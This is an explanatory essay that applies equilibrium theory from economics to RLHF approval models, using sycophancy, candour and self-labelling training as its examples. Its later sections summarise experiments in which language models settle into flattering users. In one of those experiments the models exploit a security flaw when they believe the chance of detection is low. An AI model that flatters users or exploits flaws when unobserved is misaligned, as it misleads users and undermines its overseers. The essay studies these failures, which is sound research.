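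Coate and Loury's model is the closer analogy for an overseer and an agent because the quality of the work depends on how the judge treats it. Suppose overseers expect an assistant's criticisms to be careless, and mark a criticism down whenever they cannot easily tell whether it is right. More accurate criticisms then earn little extra reward, so training leaves them careless.

The analogy also suggests that telling overseers to be more generous could backfire. Coate and Loury consider a rule that forces employers to promote both groups at the same rate. If the group that employers expect less of is small enough, employers comply by promoting some of its members who failed the test, which gives the group less reason to acquire the skill. With the numbers above, the only stable outcome has 20% of the group skilled, down from 40% before the rule. Overseers required to approve a quota of candid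 answers, good or bad, might similarly remove the incentive to make them good.

But the analogy fails in two respects. First, no single employer in the model can change workers' incentives, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. A developer who controls both the policy and the collection of ratings can experiment, and Coate and Loury note that a lone employer who understood the situation would experiment too. Second, the employers' belief is about a skill, which workers have or lack regardless of what anyone thinks of them, whereas an approval forecast is about an opinion. Approval of candour can therefore fall even if the criticism is as good as ever.

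### Signals that mean nothing

When there are several equilibria, an irrelevant event can decide between them. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, used sunspots as an example of something everyone can observe that has no direct effect on the economy. Azariadis had published a similar result in 1981. Suppose all depositors believe that people run on the bank only in months with many sunspots. In those months each depositor expects the others to run and therefore runs too, while in other months each of them waits, so the belief is always right. Diamond and Dybvig used this idea to explain why people put money in a bank that might suffer a run. If the signal for a run is rare enough, the bank is still worth using. They add that the signal could also be a poor earnings report or a run on another bank.

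Duffy and Fisher (2005) produced the first direct evidence of such equilibria, in laboratory markets. The signal worked only if traders shared an understanding of what it meant. It mattered in a market where information spread slowly, but not always in one where information spread quickly.

A version number could act as a sunspot for an assistant. If overseers came to believe that even-numbered versions give useful criticism and odd-numbered ones only nitpick, they might welcome candour from one version and resent it from the next. An approval model trained on either version's ratings would be accurate. The random numbers used in training can't act as sunspots because overseers never see them, but they could still affect which equilibrium learning reaches.

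### Do ratings depend on what overseers expect?

All of this assumes that approval depends on what overseers expect of the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption. It starts with the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, the long one for a driver who sometimes slips. Someone comparing videos of the two routes therefore has to guess how well the car will drive after training. If she overestimates the car and prefers the cliff road, she may train it to take that road and drive off the edge.

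The preference model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores each action by how good it would be if the agent then behaved as the labeller imagines. In a small example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice, between +10 and −10. If the labeller thinks the agent will choose −10 with probability q, the risky action is worth 10 − 20q to her, so she prefers it when q is below one half.

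They first simulated labellers with right and wrong beliefs about a clumsy agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were subject to random noise, labels from a labeller who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for a labeller who assumed no noise. But at a noise level of 10%, labels from the labeller who assumed no noise led to a higher average return (3.11 against 1.47).

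In the experiment with people, which used a driving simulator, some participants first watched a car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared 15 pairs of videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Participants who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, meaning that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

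This is fairly weak evidence that expectations affect ratings. Of 259 recruits, only 146 passed the checks on attention and data quality. Dandekar and colleagues then analysed 46 people per group and used only the answers in which participants had reported extremely high confidence. The study also took place in one sitting, with no retraining, so it could not measure the slope of a response map.

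The slope might even be negative in this setting. Suppose a high forecast of approval for fast driving makes a mediocre car drive faster. It crashes more, and overseers lose confidence in it and start to prefer caution. The high forecast then lowers approval, so there is at most one equilibrium. With a skilled car, fast driving that goes well could build confidence and raise approval. Dandekar and colleagues tested neither case. Their result supports the link from expectations to ratings, but it is unknown whether the loop is strong enough to create several equilibria for either driving or candour.

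### Why accuracy cannot choose between them

On the candour curve, the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally accurate. They also score the same against individual yes-or-no ratings, because the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both. The middle equilibrium, at 0.6, has an expected error of 0.24, so a developer who chose by this score would rank it below the equilibrium at 0.1, where overseers hardly ever approve of candour.

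Choosing the equilibrium with the highest approval is no better as a general rule, since people may strongly approve of flattery that harms them. Economists can rank the equilibria in Coate and Loury's model because profits and wages mean the same in each. Approval is not comparable in this way, because overseers' standards differ between equilibria, and overseers who are used to soothing answers may sincerely prefer them. A ranking needs some outside measure, such as whether users' plans succeed after the assistant comments on them. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the more cautious option of using a self-fulfilling predictor only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable.

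In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an accurate self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad. He imagined a donor who has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks you to predict the gift. If the donor then gives £1 less than you predict, the only accurate prediction is zero, and you get nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than you predict, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The £1 adjustment decides which of these you get, and the amount on the original cheque has no effect. The donor's response map has a slope of exactly one, the value at which Cooper and John's multiplier becomes infinite.

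Armstrong accepts that real donors are less perverse and have limited money. He worries more about predictions that prompt people to do something new. In one of his examples, the owner of a profitable company asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If it forecasts zero, she expects a disaster and closes the company, so there is no profit. If it forecasts a hundred times the usual profit, she looks for a project that might earn that much and stakes everything on it, and the project succeeds. In a more fanciful version, the digits of the forecast spell out advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns the predicted sum.

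A commenter objected that a naive predictor, which only extends patterns in past data, would never reach such extremes because its data contain nothing like them. Armstrong replied that it could get there gradually, because even ordinary forecasts change people's behaviour a little, and a predictor that learns which forecasts come true also learns how to influence people.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that a simple approval model would arrive at a coded message by chance. It is much less reassuring about candour, where the bad equilibrium is well within the ordinary range of approval rates. If a model first forecasts 0.5 and developers retrain it each time overseers' habits have settled, its next two forecasts are 0.476 and 0.446, and later ones keep falling towards 0.1.

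## Forecasts that stay wrong about actions never tried

If the assistant in the candour example never gave candid answers, a false forecast about candour could last indefinitely, because there would be no ratings of candid answers to contradict it. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

### Correct about what happens, wrong about what would happen

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and these beliefs are correct about everything that occurs during play. Beliefs about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes can still be false. Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires those beliefs to be correct too. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, credits Battigalli with independently introducing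 self-confirming equilibrium in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium".

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) illustrates the difference with a simplified model of taxation. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Under high redistribution investing does not pay, so the citizen does not invest, and the government gets a payoff of 1.5. The government believes that the citizen would not invest under low redistribution either, which would leave it with a payoff of 1. In fact the citizen would invest and the government would get 2, but the government never finds this out because it never tries low redistribution.

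High redistribution is also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, but only one in which the citizen really would refuse to invest under low redistribution, which would leave both players worse off. Self-confirming and Nash equilibria can differ in their outcomes when players have to learn the odds of chance events from experience. This applies to an approval model, because overseers' approval of an untried kind of answer is like a chance event with unknown odds. It is hard to give general conditions under which the outcomes must coincide. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to a theorem in the 1993 paper about such conditions.

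A forecast that is too optimistic tends to correct itself. If a government wrongly expects a program to work well, it adopts the program and sees it fail. Similarly, an approval model that overrates some kind of answer will soon receive ratings that show the error, because the policy will give many such answers. An approval model that underrates a kind of answer may never receive the ratings that would correct it. After many rounds of retraining, an approval model's remaining errors about rare answers should therefore mostly be underestimates.

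Errors of this sort cost players money in laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers do not learn whether the responder would have accepted a less generous offer. Fudenberg and Levine estimate that this ignorance costs proposers three to five times as much as responders lose by knowingly rejecting ungenerous offers.

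### Sargent's inflation example

The economist Thomas Sargent devised an example in which a government's own policy produces the data that support its mistaken model. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture from an online economics course, works through the numbers. In the economy it describes, unemployment U depends on inflation y and on the inflation x that the public expected:

U = 5 − (y − x) + a random shock.

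Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment. The public forecasts policy correctly, so surprises average zero and unemployment averages 5% whatever the government does. Zero inflation would therefore be best. But the government believes in a fixed trade-off between unemployment (U) and inflation (y). It estimates the trade-off from past data, then chooses inflation to minimize U² + y². Actual inflation misses its target by small random amounts, and these misses are the only surprises. Unemployment is also subject to random shocks of the same typical size.

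Suppose the government regresses unemployment, U, on inflation, y. Whenever inflation is accidentally one point higher, unemployment is on average one point lower, so the estimated slope is −1. The equilibrium estimate is U = 10 − y. Given this line, the government's best choice is y = 5. The line then predicts U = 5, which is the unemployment the government observes.

Now suppose the government regresses inflation on unemployment and then solves the equation for unemployment. Half of the variation in unemployment comes from shocks unrelated to inflation, so when unemployment is one point higher, inflation is on average only half a point lower. The solved equation therefore seems to show that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. The equilibrium estimate is now U = 25 − 2y, and the best choice is y = 10, where predicted unemployment is again 5. Changing the direction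 of the regression has doubled average inflation, even though the economy and the government's goals are the same. Both equilibria are "E-stable", meaning a government learning by least squares can converge to them.

With the first regression, the government is right about everything it sees but wrong about policies it has not tried. It expects zero inflation to bring 10% unemployment, but unemployment would return to 5% once the public adjusted. With the second regression, it also misjudges the effect of the surprises it sees in every period.

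By analogy, something similar could happen with approval. Suppose overseers prefer answers that are slightly more flattering than they expected. Answers that happen to be more flattering then get higher ratings, so training increases flattery. Once overseers expect the new level, the gain disappears, but in the next batch the answers that happen to be more flattering again get higher ratings. The approval model would fit these ratings well and still be wrong about how overseers would rate an assistant that had stopped flattering them.

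### Berk-Nash equilibrium

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) broaden the 1993 definition to cover a government that is mistaken about what it observes. Their agent considers a set of models, each of which assigns a probability to every consequence of every action. If the set does not include the truth, the agent's view of the world is "misspecified". In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent does what is best given its belief, and it believes only in the models from the set that best fit the data from its own behaviour.

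For a single agent, the measure of misfit is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) E[ln(Q(y|x) / Q_θ(y|x))],

where σ(x) is the share of the time that the agent takes action x, Q(y|x) is the true probability of consequence y after that action, and Q_θ(y|x) is its probability according to model θ. Each term is zero if the model is right about that action and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so errors about it do not count.

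When the set of models the agent considers includes the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the data single out one set of predictions, and a self-confirming equilibrium if several sets of predictions fit the data equally well. Berk-Nash equilibrium also covers cases where the models leave out the truth, and in those cases an agent can stay wrong about actions it takes all the time.

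One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent random draws, so the feedback has no effect. Students who have just done badly usually do better next time, and students who have just done well usually do worse. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism works and praise backfires, and ends up criticising even some above-average performances. Giving more praise and criticism would not correct the belief, because none of the models the instructor considers includes the real explanation.

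Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one such equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. They also prove that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one of these equilibria.

### Flattery and honesty on a single scale

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory to explain why sycophancy persists in language models. In their model, a user states a false belief, an agent agrees with it or corrects it, and the user then approves or disapproves. The true approval rates, p_S for sycophantic answers and p_H for honest ones, are fixed. The agent estimates both rates with a single parameter θ. It assumes that users approve of sycophancy with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who like both or dislike both.

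Let s be the share of the agent's answers that are sycophantic. The value of θ that best fits the resulting ratings is

θ* = s·p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H).

In effect, the agent counts an approved sycophantic answer and a rejected honest answer as the same kind of evidence, and θ* is the share of all its answers that provide such evidence. It prefers sycophancy when θ* is above one half and honesty when below. Leaving aside rates of exactly 50%, there are four possibilities.

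| True approval rates | Agent with the single scale | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy above 50%, honesty below | Always sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Honesty above 50%, sycophancy below | Always honest | Honest |
| Both above 50% | Settles on either, depending on where it starts | Chooses whichever has the higher rate |
| Both below 50% | Keeps switching | Chooses whichever has the higher rate |

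When users dislike both kinds of answer, each kind looks bad while the agent is using it, and the single scale makes the other look good. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a cycle with no equilibrium, by which they mean that no single action is an equilibrium. A mixture of the two is, as Esponda and Pouzo's theorem requires. With approval of 20% for sycophancy and 40% for honesty, θ* is one half when a quarter of the answers are sycophantic. An agent that learns from its whole history flatters whenever the sycophantic share of its past answers is below a quarter and is honest whenever it is above, so the share approaches a quarter while the agent keeps switching. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows more generally that, under a condition that holds here, if the shares of an agent's actions converge, they converge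 to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even if the actions never settle.

The case where users like both is more worrying, because honesty can lose even when it is the more popular. Suppose users approve of 60% of sycophantic answers and 80% of honest ones. Then

θ* = 0.6s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.4s.

An agent that always flatters learns θ* = 0.6. It correctly predicts 60% approval for sycophancy but predicts 40% for honesty, half the true figure. It therefore continues to flatter and never receives the ratings for honesty that would reveal the error. An agent that is always honest learns θ* = 0.2, correctly predicts 80% approval for honesty, and wrongly predicts 20% for sycophancy. Only the first agent's error reduces the approval it receives.

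The agent's preference switches at s = 0.75, where θ* equals one half. If 80% of its answers are sycophantic, it predicts 52% approval for sycophancy and 48% for honesty, so it still prefers sycophancy. Users approve of most of the other 20%, which are honest, but under its model the agent can interpret their approval only as evidence that users dislike agreement.

Here the forecast of 40% for honesty is false throughout, and an audit that showed users honest answers would immediately reveal the true rate of 80%. The fault in the candour example is different, because there the overseers' tastes adapted and a forecast of 10% became true.

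### Experiments on six model families

To test the four regions, Xu and colleagues gave language models a series of questions in which the user asserted something false, such as that the earth is flat. The model could agree or correct the user, and was told to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". Each answer scored 1 or 0 at random, with fixed odds. The prompt listed the model's last ten choices and their scores, with an instruction to look there for what was rewarded. The researchers tested 100 combinations of the two approval rates, with ten runs of 50 questions for each combination.

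The six models were Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The median frequency of sycophancy over the last ten questions was close to zero when honesty's rate was high and sycophancy's was low, and close to 100% when the rates were reversed. When both rates were high, results varied widely between runs, and some runs became stuck in sycophancy. The models changed their answer most often when both rates were low.

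The pattern matches the theory, but a simpler learner would also produce it. This learner keeps separate estimates of the rates for honesty and sycophancy, always chooses the one with the higher estimate, and assumes 50% for either if its last ten records contain no example of it. When both rates are high, it will tend to stay with whichever it tried first. When both are low, it will keep switching, because whichever it is using will soon look worse than the 50% it assumes for the other. The results are therefore evidence that the models do not know both rates from the start, but they do not show that the models put honesty and agreement on one scale.

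Xu and colleagues also tested deception. A model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it escaped detection and losing 100 if it did not. Exploiting pays better on average only when the chance of detection is below 45%. The researchers varied this chance from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and gave the models three different sets of instructions:

- One said that the risk was under 10% and that the model rarely updates this estimate, even after failures. Models with these instructions exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when detection was certain.
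- Another said that the risk was over 90%. These models almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk.
- The last told the model to estimate the risk from experience but to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. These models exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes when the risk was well above 45%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on an agent's prior beliefs than on the actual risks. But the first two sets of instructions told the models what to believe, and one of those sets told them to disregard evidence, so the results may mostly show that the models followed instructions.

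In both experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed, and the models learned only from a short record of their own choices in the prompt. The results are some evidence that language models can get stuck when they learn this way. Testing whether training on human approval gets stuck in the same way would require repeatedly retraining a model on ratings of its own answers.

### Is a better model enough?

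Xu and colleagues want developers to change what an agent can believe, an approach they call "subjective model engineering". In the sycophancy model, the obvious change is to replace the single scale with separate parameters for the two approval rates. The comparison in the table seems to support this, because an agent that knows both rates always makes the more popular choice.

But an agent can have a parameter for each rate without knowing the rates. Suppose an agent with two parameters initially guesses that users approve of 40% of honest answers, and it always flatters. It learns that users approve of 60% of sycophantic answers but learns nothing about honest ones. It can keep predicting 40% for honesty forever, just like the agent with the single scale. It is in a self-confirming equilibrium even though its model can represent the truth. Xu and colleagues make the same point in their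 analysis of deception, where an agent that never deceives learns nothing about the risk of being caught, so every belief its model allows about that risk remains possible.

They see an advantage in this, because an agent whose model allows only high estimates of the risk of deception will never try it and so never learn otherwise. But the same pessimism can hinder honesty. An agent whose model cannot predict that users will approve of being corrected will keep flattering them, and so never learn how they would respond to correction.

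The better model does greatly reduce the exploration needed. With the single scale, more than 25% of answers must be honest before the agent comes to prefer honesty. In general, when users like both kinds of answer, the required share is

(p_S − 0.5) / (p_S + p_H − 1),

so it rises as sycophancy becomes more popular. With approval of 80% for sycophancy and 90% for honesty, it is 43%. An agent with two parameters needs only some positive share of honest answers, however small, as long as it lasts. If 1% of 10,000 answers are honest, the agent has 100 ratings of honesty, which is enough to estimate the 80% approval rate with a standard error of four points. With the same data, the single-scale agent predicts about 40%, and more data with the same mix would not change that.

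The drift penalty in RLHF supplies some exploration automatically, because it keeps the policy from abandoning any answer that the starting policy gives. Suppose the starting policy gives honest and sycophantic answers equally often, the penalty always measures drift from that policy, and the reward is the forecast approval rate. If the forecasts are 60% for sycophancy and 40% for honesty, and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the formula for the penalised policy gives 12% honest answers, which is plenty of exploration for an agent with two parameters.

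A 12% share of honest answers is enough even for the single-scale agent, although it is below the threshold. After each refit, the gap between the two forecasts narrows and the honest share grows, from 12% to 26%, then 52%, then 90%. With β = 0.05, the honest share stops at about 3%, and the forecast for honesty stays near 41%. An agent with two parameters would correct its forecast in that case, because it would learn the true rate from a steady 2% or 3% of honest answers. With β = 0.01, only about two answers in a billion would be honest at the start, so in practice neither agent would learn anything about honesty.

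These figures come from applying the standard RLHF formula to a toy model with either one parameter or a separate parameter for each kind of answer. A real reward model is a neural network that uses what it has learned from common answers to score rare ones, so it could make either kind of mistake. The calculation does suggest that optimising harder, with a smaller penalty, makes both mistakes more likely to last.

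### The costs and limits of exploring

Exploration means giving answers that the forecast rates as worse, and some of them will be worse. Fudenberg and Levine studied how much exploration a rational learner would accept. In their simulations, the learner could keep an existing policy, worth as much as a 50% chance of success, or try a new one whose chance of success was unknown. They measured the share of time the learner spent on the better policy, giving earlier periods more weight.

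In one case, the new policy succeeds 60% of the time, but the learner initially expects 40%. A learner that values each period half as much as the one before never tries the new policy and scores zero. A learner that values each period 90% as much as the one before scores 0.51. But when the true rate is 75% and the learner expects 25%, even the more patient learner never tries the new policy. Learners who do try a better policy typically either discover its value quickly or give up after a few unlucky results.

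The RLHF objective does not reward answers for the information their ratings would provide, so a policy trained on it resembles the least patient learner. Any exploration has to come from the drift penalty, randomness in sampling, or a deliberate decision by developers. Deliberate exploration means giving some users answers that the system predicts they will dislike, which is easier to justify for writing style than for medical advice.

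Developers can avoid part of this problem by collecting ratings of answers that the policy would not have given. In a related result, Formenti proves that when players suspect that all their models are wrong, more informative feedback about what others do shrinks the set of self-confirming equilibria.

Some false beliefs survive even when everyone is patient and rational. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine explain this with one of Hammurabi's laws. An accused man had to jump into a river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on the false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the authorities didn't teach people that lightning strikes criminals, which would have been easier.

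Fudenberg and Levine argue that the belief about lightning would not last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened and find that lightning did not strike them. Someone testing the belief about the river would have to make false accusations and see how often innocent people drown. But accusers get a chance to act only after a crime, and crimes are rare as long as people believe in the river. An accuser who experimented would take a serious risk to learn something that might never be useful again. Fudenberg and Levine prove, for a class of simple games, that false beliefs can survive among patient learners if they concern events at least two steps away from normal play. Patient learners do correct false beliefs about events one step away when the correction would change what they do.

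An assistant's approval model might similarly predict, wrongly, that overseers dislike an assistant that stands by its criticism when a user objects. If the assistant rarely criticises, users rarely object, and the prediction is rarely tested. If it explores at random 1% of the time at each step, it will criticise and then stand firm in only one conversation in 10,000. The theorem does not strictly apply, because it assumes that each player moves at most once, but the second step is similarly hard to reach.

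### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also be wrong about an untried action through logic alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about, describes the "five-and-ten problem". An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so brings more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10.

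Surprisingly, if the agent searches long enough, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose there were a proof of P. The agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, because the agent would get $5. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not take the $10. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, as we just did for P, then one can prove the statement. P is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

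As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent rejects an action because of a prediction about it, and the prediction stands because the agent rejects the action. But the always-flattering agent's prediction is false and has simply never been tested, whereas P is technically true but useless as advice. More thinking does not help, because the agent has made no logical error. Approval models learn from ratings and do not search for proofs, so they do not face this exact problem.

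*Embedded Agency* considers a remedy called "epsilon-exploration", in which the agent takes every action with some small probability. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead, because doing something once may have different consequences from doing it regularly. The survey's example is a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would reject a candidate who was inclined to steal.

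Fudenberg and Levine give an economic example in which small experiments support a false belief. Two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. The records therefore show that a country gains nothing without a monopoly, compared with an average welfare of 3.3 with one. If both refused at once, the investor would stay, and welfare in each would be 4.

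Candour presents the same difficulty. At the low equilibrium, overseers approve 10% of occasional candid answers, as forecast, so trying one now and then only confirms the forecast. The assistant would have to be candid regularly, as if the forecast were above 60%, until overseers' habits changed.

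## When the feedback is taken from the forecast itself

In the candour example, the forecast affects the feedback through overseers' habits, but it can also do so more directly. Suppose a rater works through a queue of answers on a screen that fills in each score with the approval model's prediction. If the rater clicks "accept" without reading, the model trains on its own output, and its prediction is counted as correct.

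### A label that is partly a copy

Let the label be a share s of the forecast p plus a share 1 − s of an independent truth R, such as the rating overseers would give if they never saw the forecast:

f(p) = s·p + (1 − s)·R.

Setting f(p) = p gives (1 − s)(p − R) = 0. If s is below one, the only solution is p = R, so even a 1% share of independent labels makes the correct forecast the only equilibrium. At s = 1, there are no independent labels, and every forecast is an equilibrium.

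A large s still does harm. Suppose R is 80%, the forecast is 40% and s is 0.9. The labels average 44%, so the forecast seems to be off by 4 points when it is really off by 40. If developers set the forecast to the average label after each batch, the gap shrinks by only a tenth per round and takes about seven rounds to halve. At s = 0.99, halving it takes 69 rounds. Cooper and John's multiplier also implies that, at s = 0.9, anything that adds one point to every label raises the equilibrium by 10 points.

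Raters also have to judge some answers of every kind independently. If they read short answers but accept the suggested scores on long ones, s is 1 for long answers, and their labels don't tie those forecasts to the truth. If raters correct a score only when it looks more than 10 points wrong, they create a range of equilibria, because every forecast within 10 points of R confirms itself. This analysis assumes that R is fixed. If overseers' habits also change R, a small independent share may not be enough, a case covered in the later section on changing the feedback.

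### A predictor with an override switch

In an account revised in 2024, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain contains many circuits that supply their own feedback most of the time. How such a circuit would learn does not depend on whether his hypothesis is correct.

The circuit is built around a short-term predictor, which forecasts a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives and adjusts itself when the forecast is wrong. Byrnes adds a switch controlled by innate circuitry, mostly in the brainstem. In defer mode, the brainstem acts on the predictor's output and also sends it back as the training signal. In override mode, the brainstem ignores the output and sends its own training signal.

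In his main example, the predictor's output controls how much digestive enzyme the body makes. The brainstem usually follows the predictor. If the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, the brainstem overrides the predictor and increases production. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, it overrides the predictor and stops production.

Deferring trains the predictor to keep its output steady, because each output is treated as the correct answer for the one just before it. If new information changes the output, the earlier output is treated as mistaken and trained toward the later one. An override trains the output before it toward the override's value. Together, deferring and overriding teach the predictor to forecast the value of the next override, however far off it is, or the average value if chance plays a part.

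Byrnes argues that the predictor can learn about an event a month away, even though it learns backwards in steps of a third of a second, because thoughts can last much longer than a step. A person can think "I'm getting lunch" on the bus and still be thinking it at the first bite, so a single meal can teach the predictor to respond to the thought.

Only overrides can determine the output's level. While the animal's situation stays the same and the brainstem defers, s is 1, so any output, high or low, confirms itself. Each override moves the output, and learning settles when the upward and downward corrections average to zero.

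Byrnes finds a possible human case in a story told by the therapist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights, so his drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. On Byrnes's reading, the boy's predictors kept forecasting fear because the view from the ladder did not change, and his brainstem kept deferring to them. Eventually the brainstem overrode them, because nothing was happening and staying alarmed uses up the body's resources. The override produced the first error signal, and the predictors learned from it. The story fits the model, but it is one man's recollection, and other theories also predict that staying near a feared thing reduces the fear.

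Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, has the same structure. It trains an estimate V of total future reward towards the target

r + γV′,

where r is the reward just received, V′ is the estimate one step later, and γ is the weight on the future. If the situation stays the same, V′ equals V, and the target is a copy of the forecast with weight γ plus some fresh information. This is the earlier formula with s = γ and R = r/(1 − γ). With γ = 1 and no reward, any constant estimate confirms itself until the episode ends and a known final value does the work of an override. Byrnes calls his circuit a hybrid of this method and ordinary supervised learning.

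He also points out that an override need not come from the outside world, because the innate circuitry can take input from other predictors that are running on their own output. For example, a person alone in bed can think of something funny, laugh, and feel real pleasure. An approval model faces a similar risk if developers correct it with a second model trained on the first model's labels. The corrections look like overrides but may contain no independent information.

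### Language models that vote on their own answers

Language models can also supply their own labels. In the simplest method, the model attempts each question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every attempt that agrees with it earns a reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this method, with 32 attempts per question, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. At its peak, the trained model scored about twice as high as the original on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, its peak score matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

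In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the test questions themselves, without their answers. The same model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

These gains are surprising because the votes were often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts produce 4 three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 4, so three attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly get no reward. This depends on the wrong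 answers being different from one another. If all ten attempts had produced 4, every reward would have been wrong.

Training makes such agreement more likely. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse a single question on which a share q of the attempts give the majority answer. If each round of training ran to its optimum, with a penalty of weight β on drift from the latest policy, it would multiply the odds q/(1 − q) by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a 40% share would grow to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training goes only part of the way each round, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, its share approaches 100% whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

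A penalty for drifting from the original policy would stop this example at 64%. But Shafayat and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of 0.001, which by the same formula is far too small to stop the drift.

To see what happens to individual problems, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 of them, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own answers. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it had started with.

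### Why wrong votes can still teach

Zuo and colleagues found that a model can do better after training than its original majority vote. In one case, the average accuracy of single attempts after training was more than 20 points above that of the original vote. This could not happen if training only made the model surer of its first answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions. All questions share the model's parameters, and at practical batch sizes, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a question comes from the other questions in the batch. The question's own label accounts for less than 1%. If wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, their combined push grows only with the square root of the number of wrong labels, while the push from what the correct labels have in common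 grows in proportion to the batch size. With unrelated errors, going from 1 question to 256 multiplies the error by 16 and the useful signal by 256.

Random errors of this kind do not change the average direction of training, but errors that follow a common rule can change it. If each reward flips with probability ε, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the update from the true answers, so flipping 20% of rewards leaves 60% of the step in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues compared several sources of reward on the same answers from one model. In the table, an alignment of 1 means the average update points the same way as with the true answers, and a negative number means it points away. Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

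| Source of the rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Alignment with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length: the longest correct answers marked wrong, the shortest wrong answers marked right | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same length rule with more flips | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | Not defined for continuous scores | 0.98 |

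At an error rate of about 20%, random flips do no lasting damage, but flips that follow answer length remove most of the useful direction. The learned reward model falls slightly but measurably short of 1 because it favours certain kinds of answer on every question. By extension, if an approval model slightly overrated flattery everywhere, larger batches could not average out the error.

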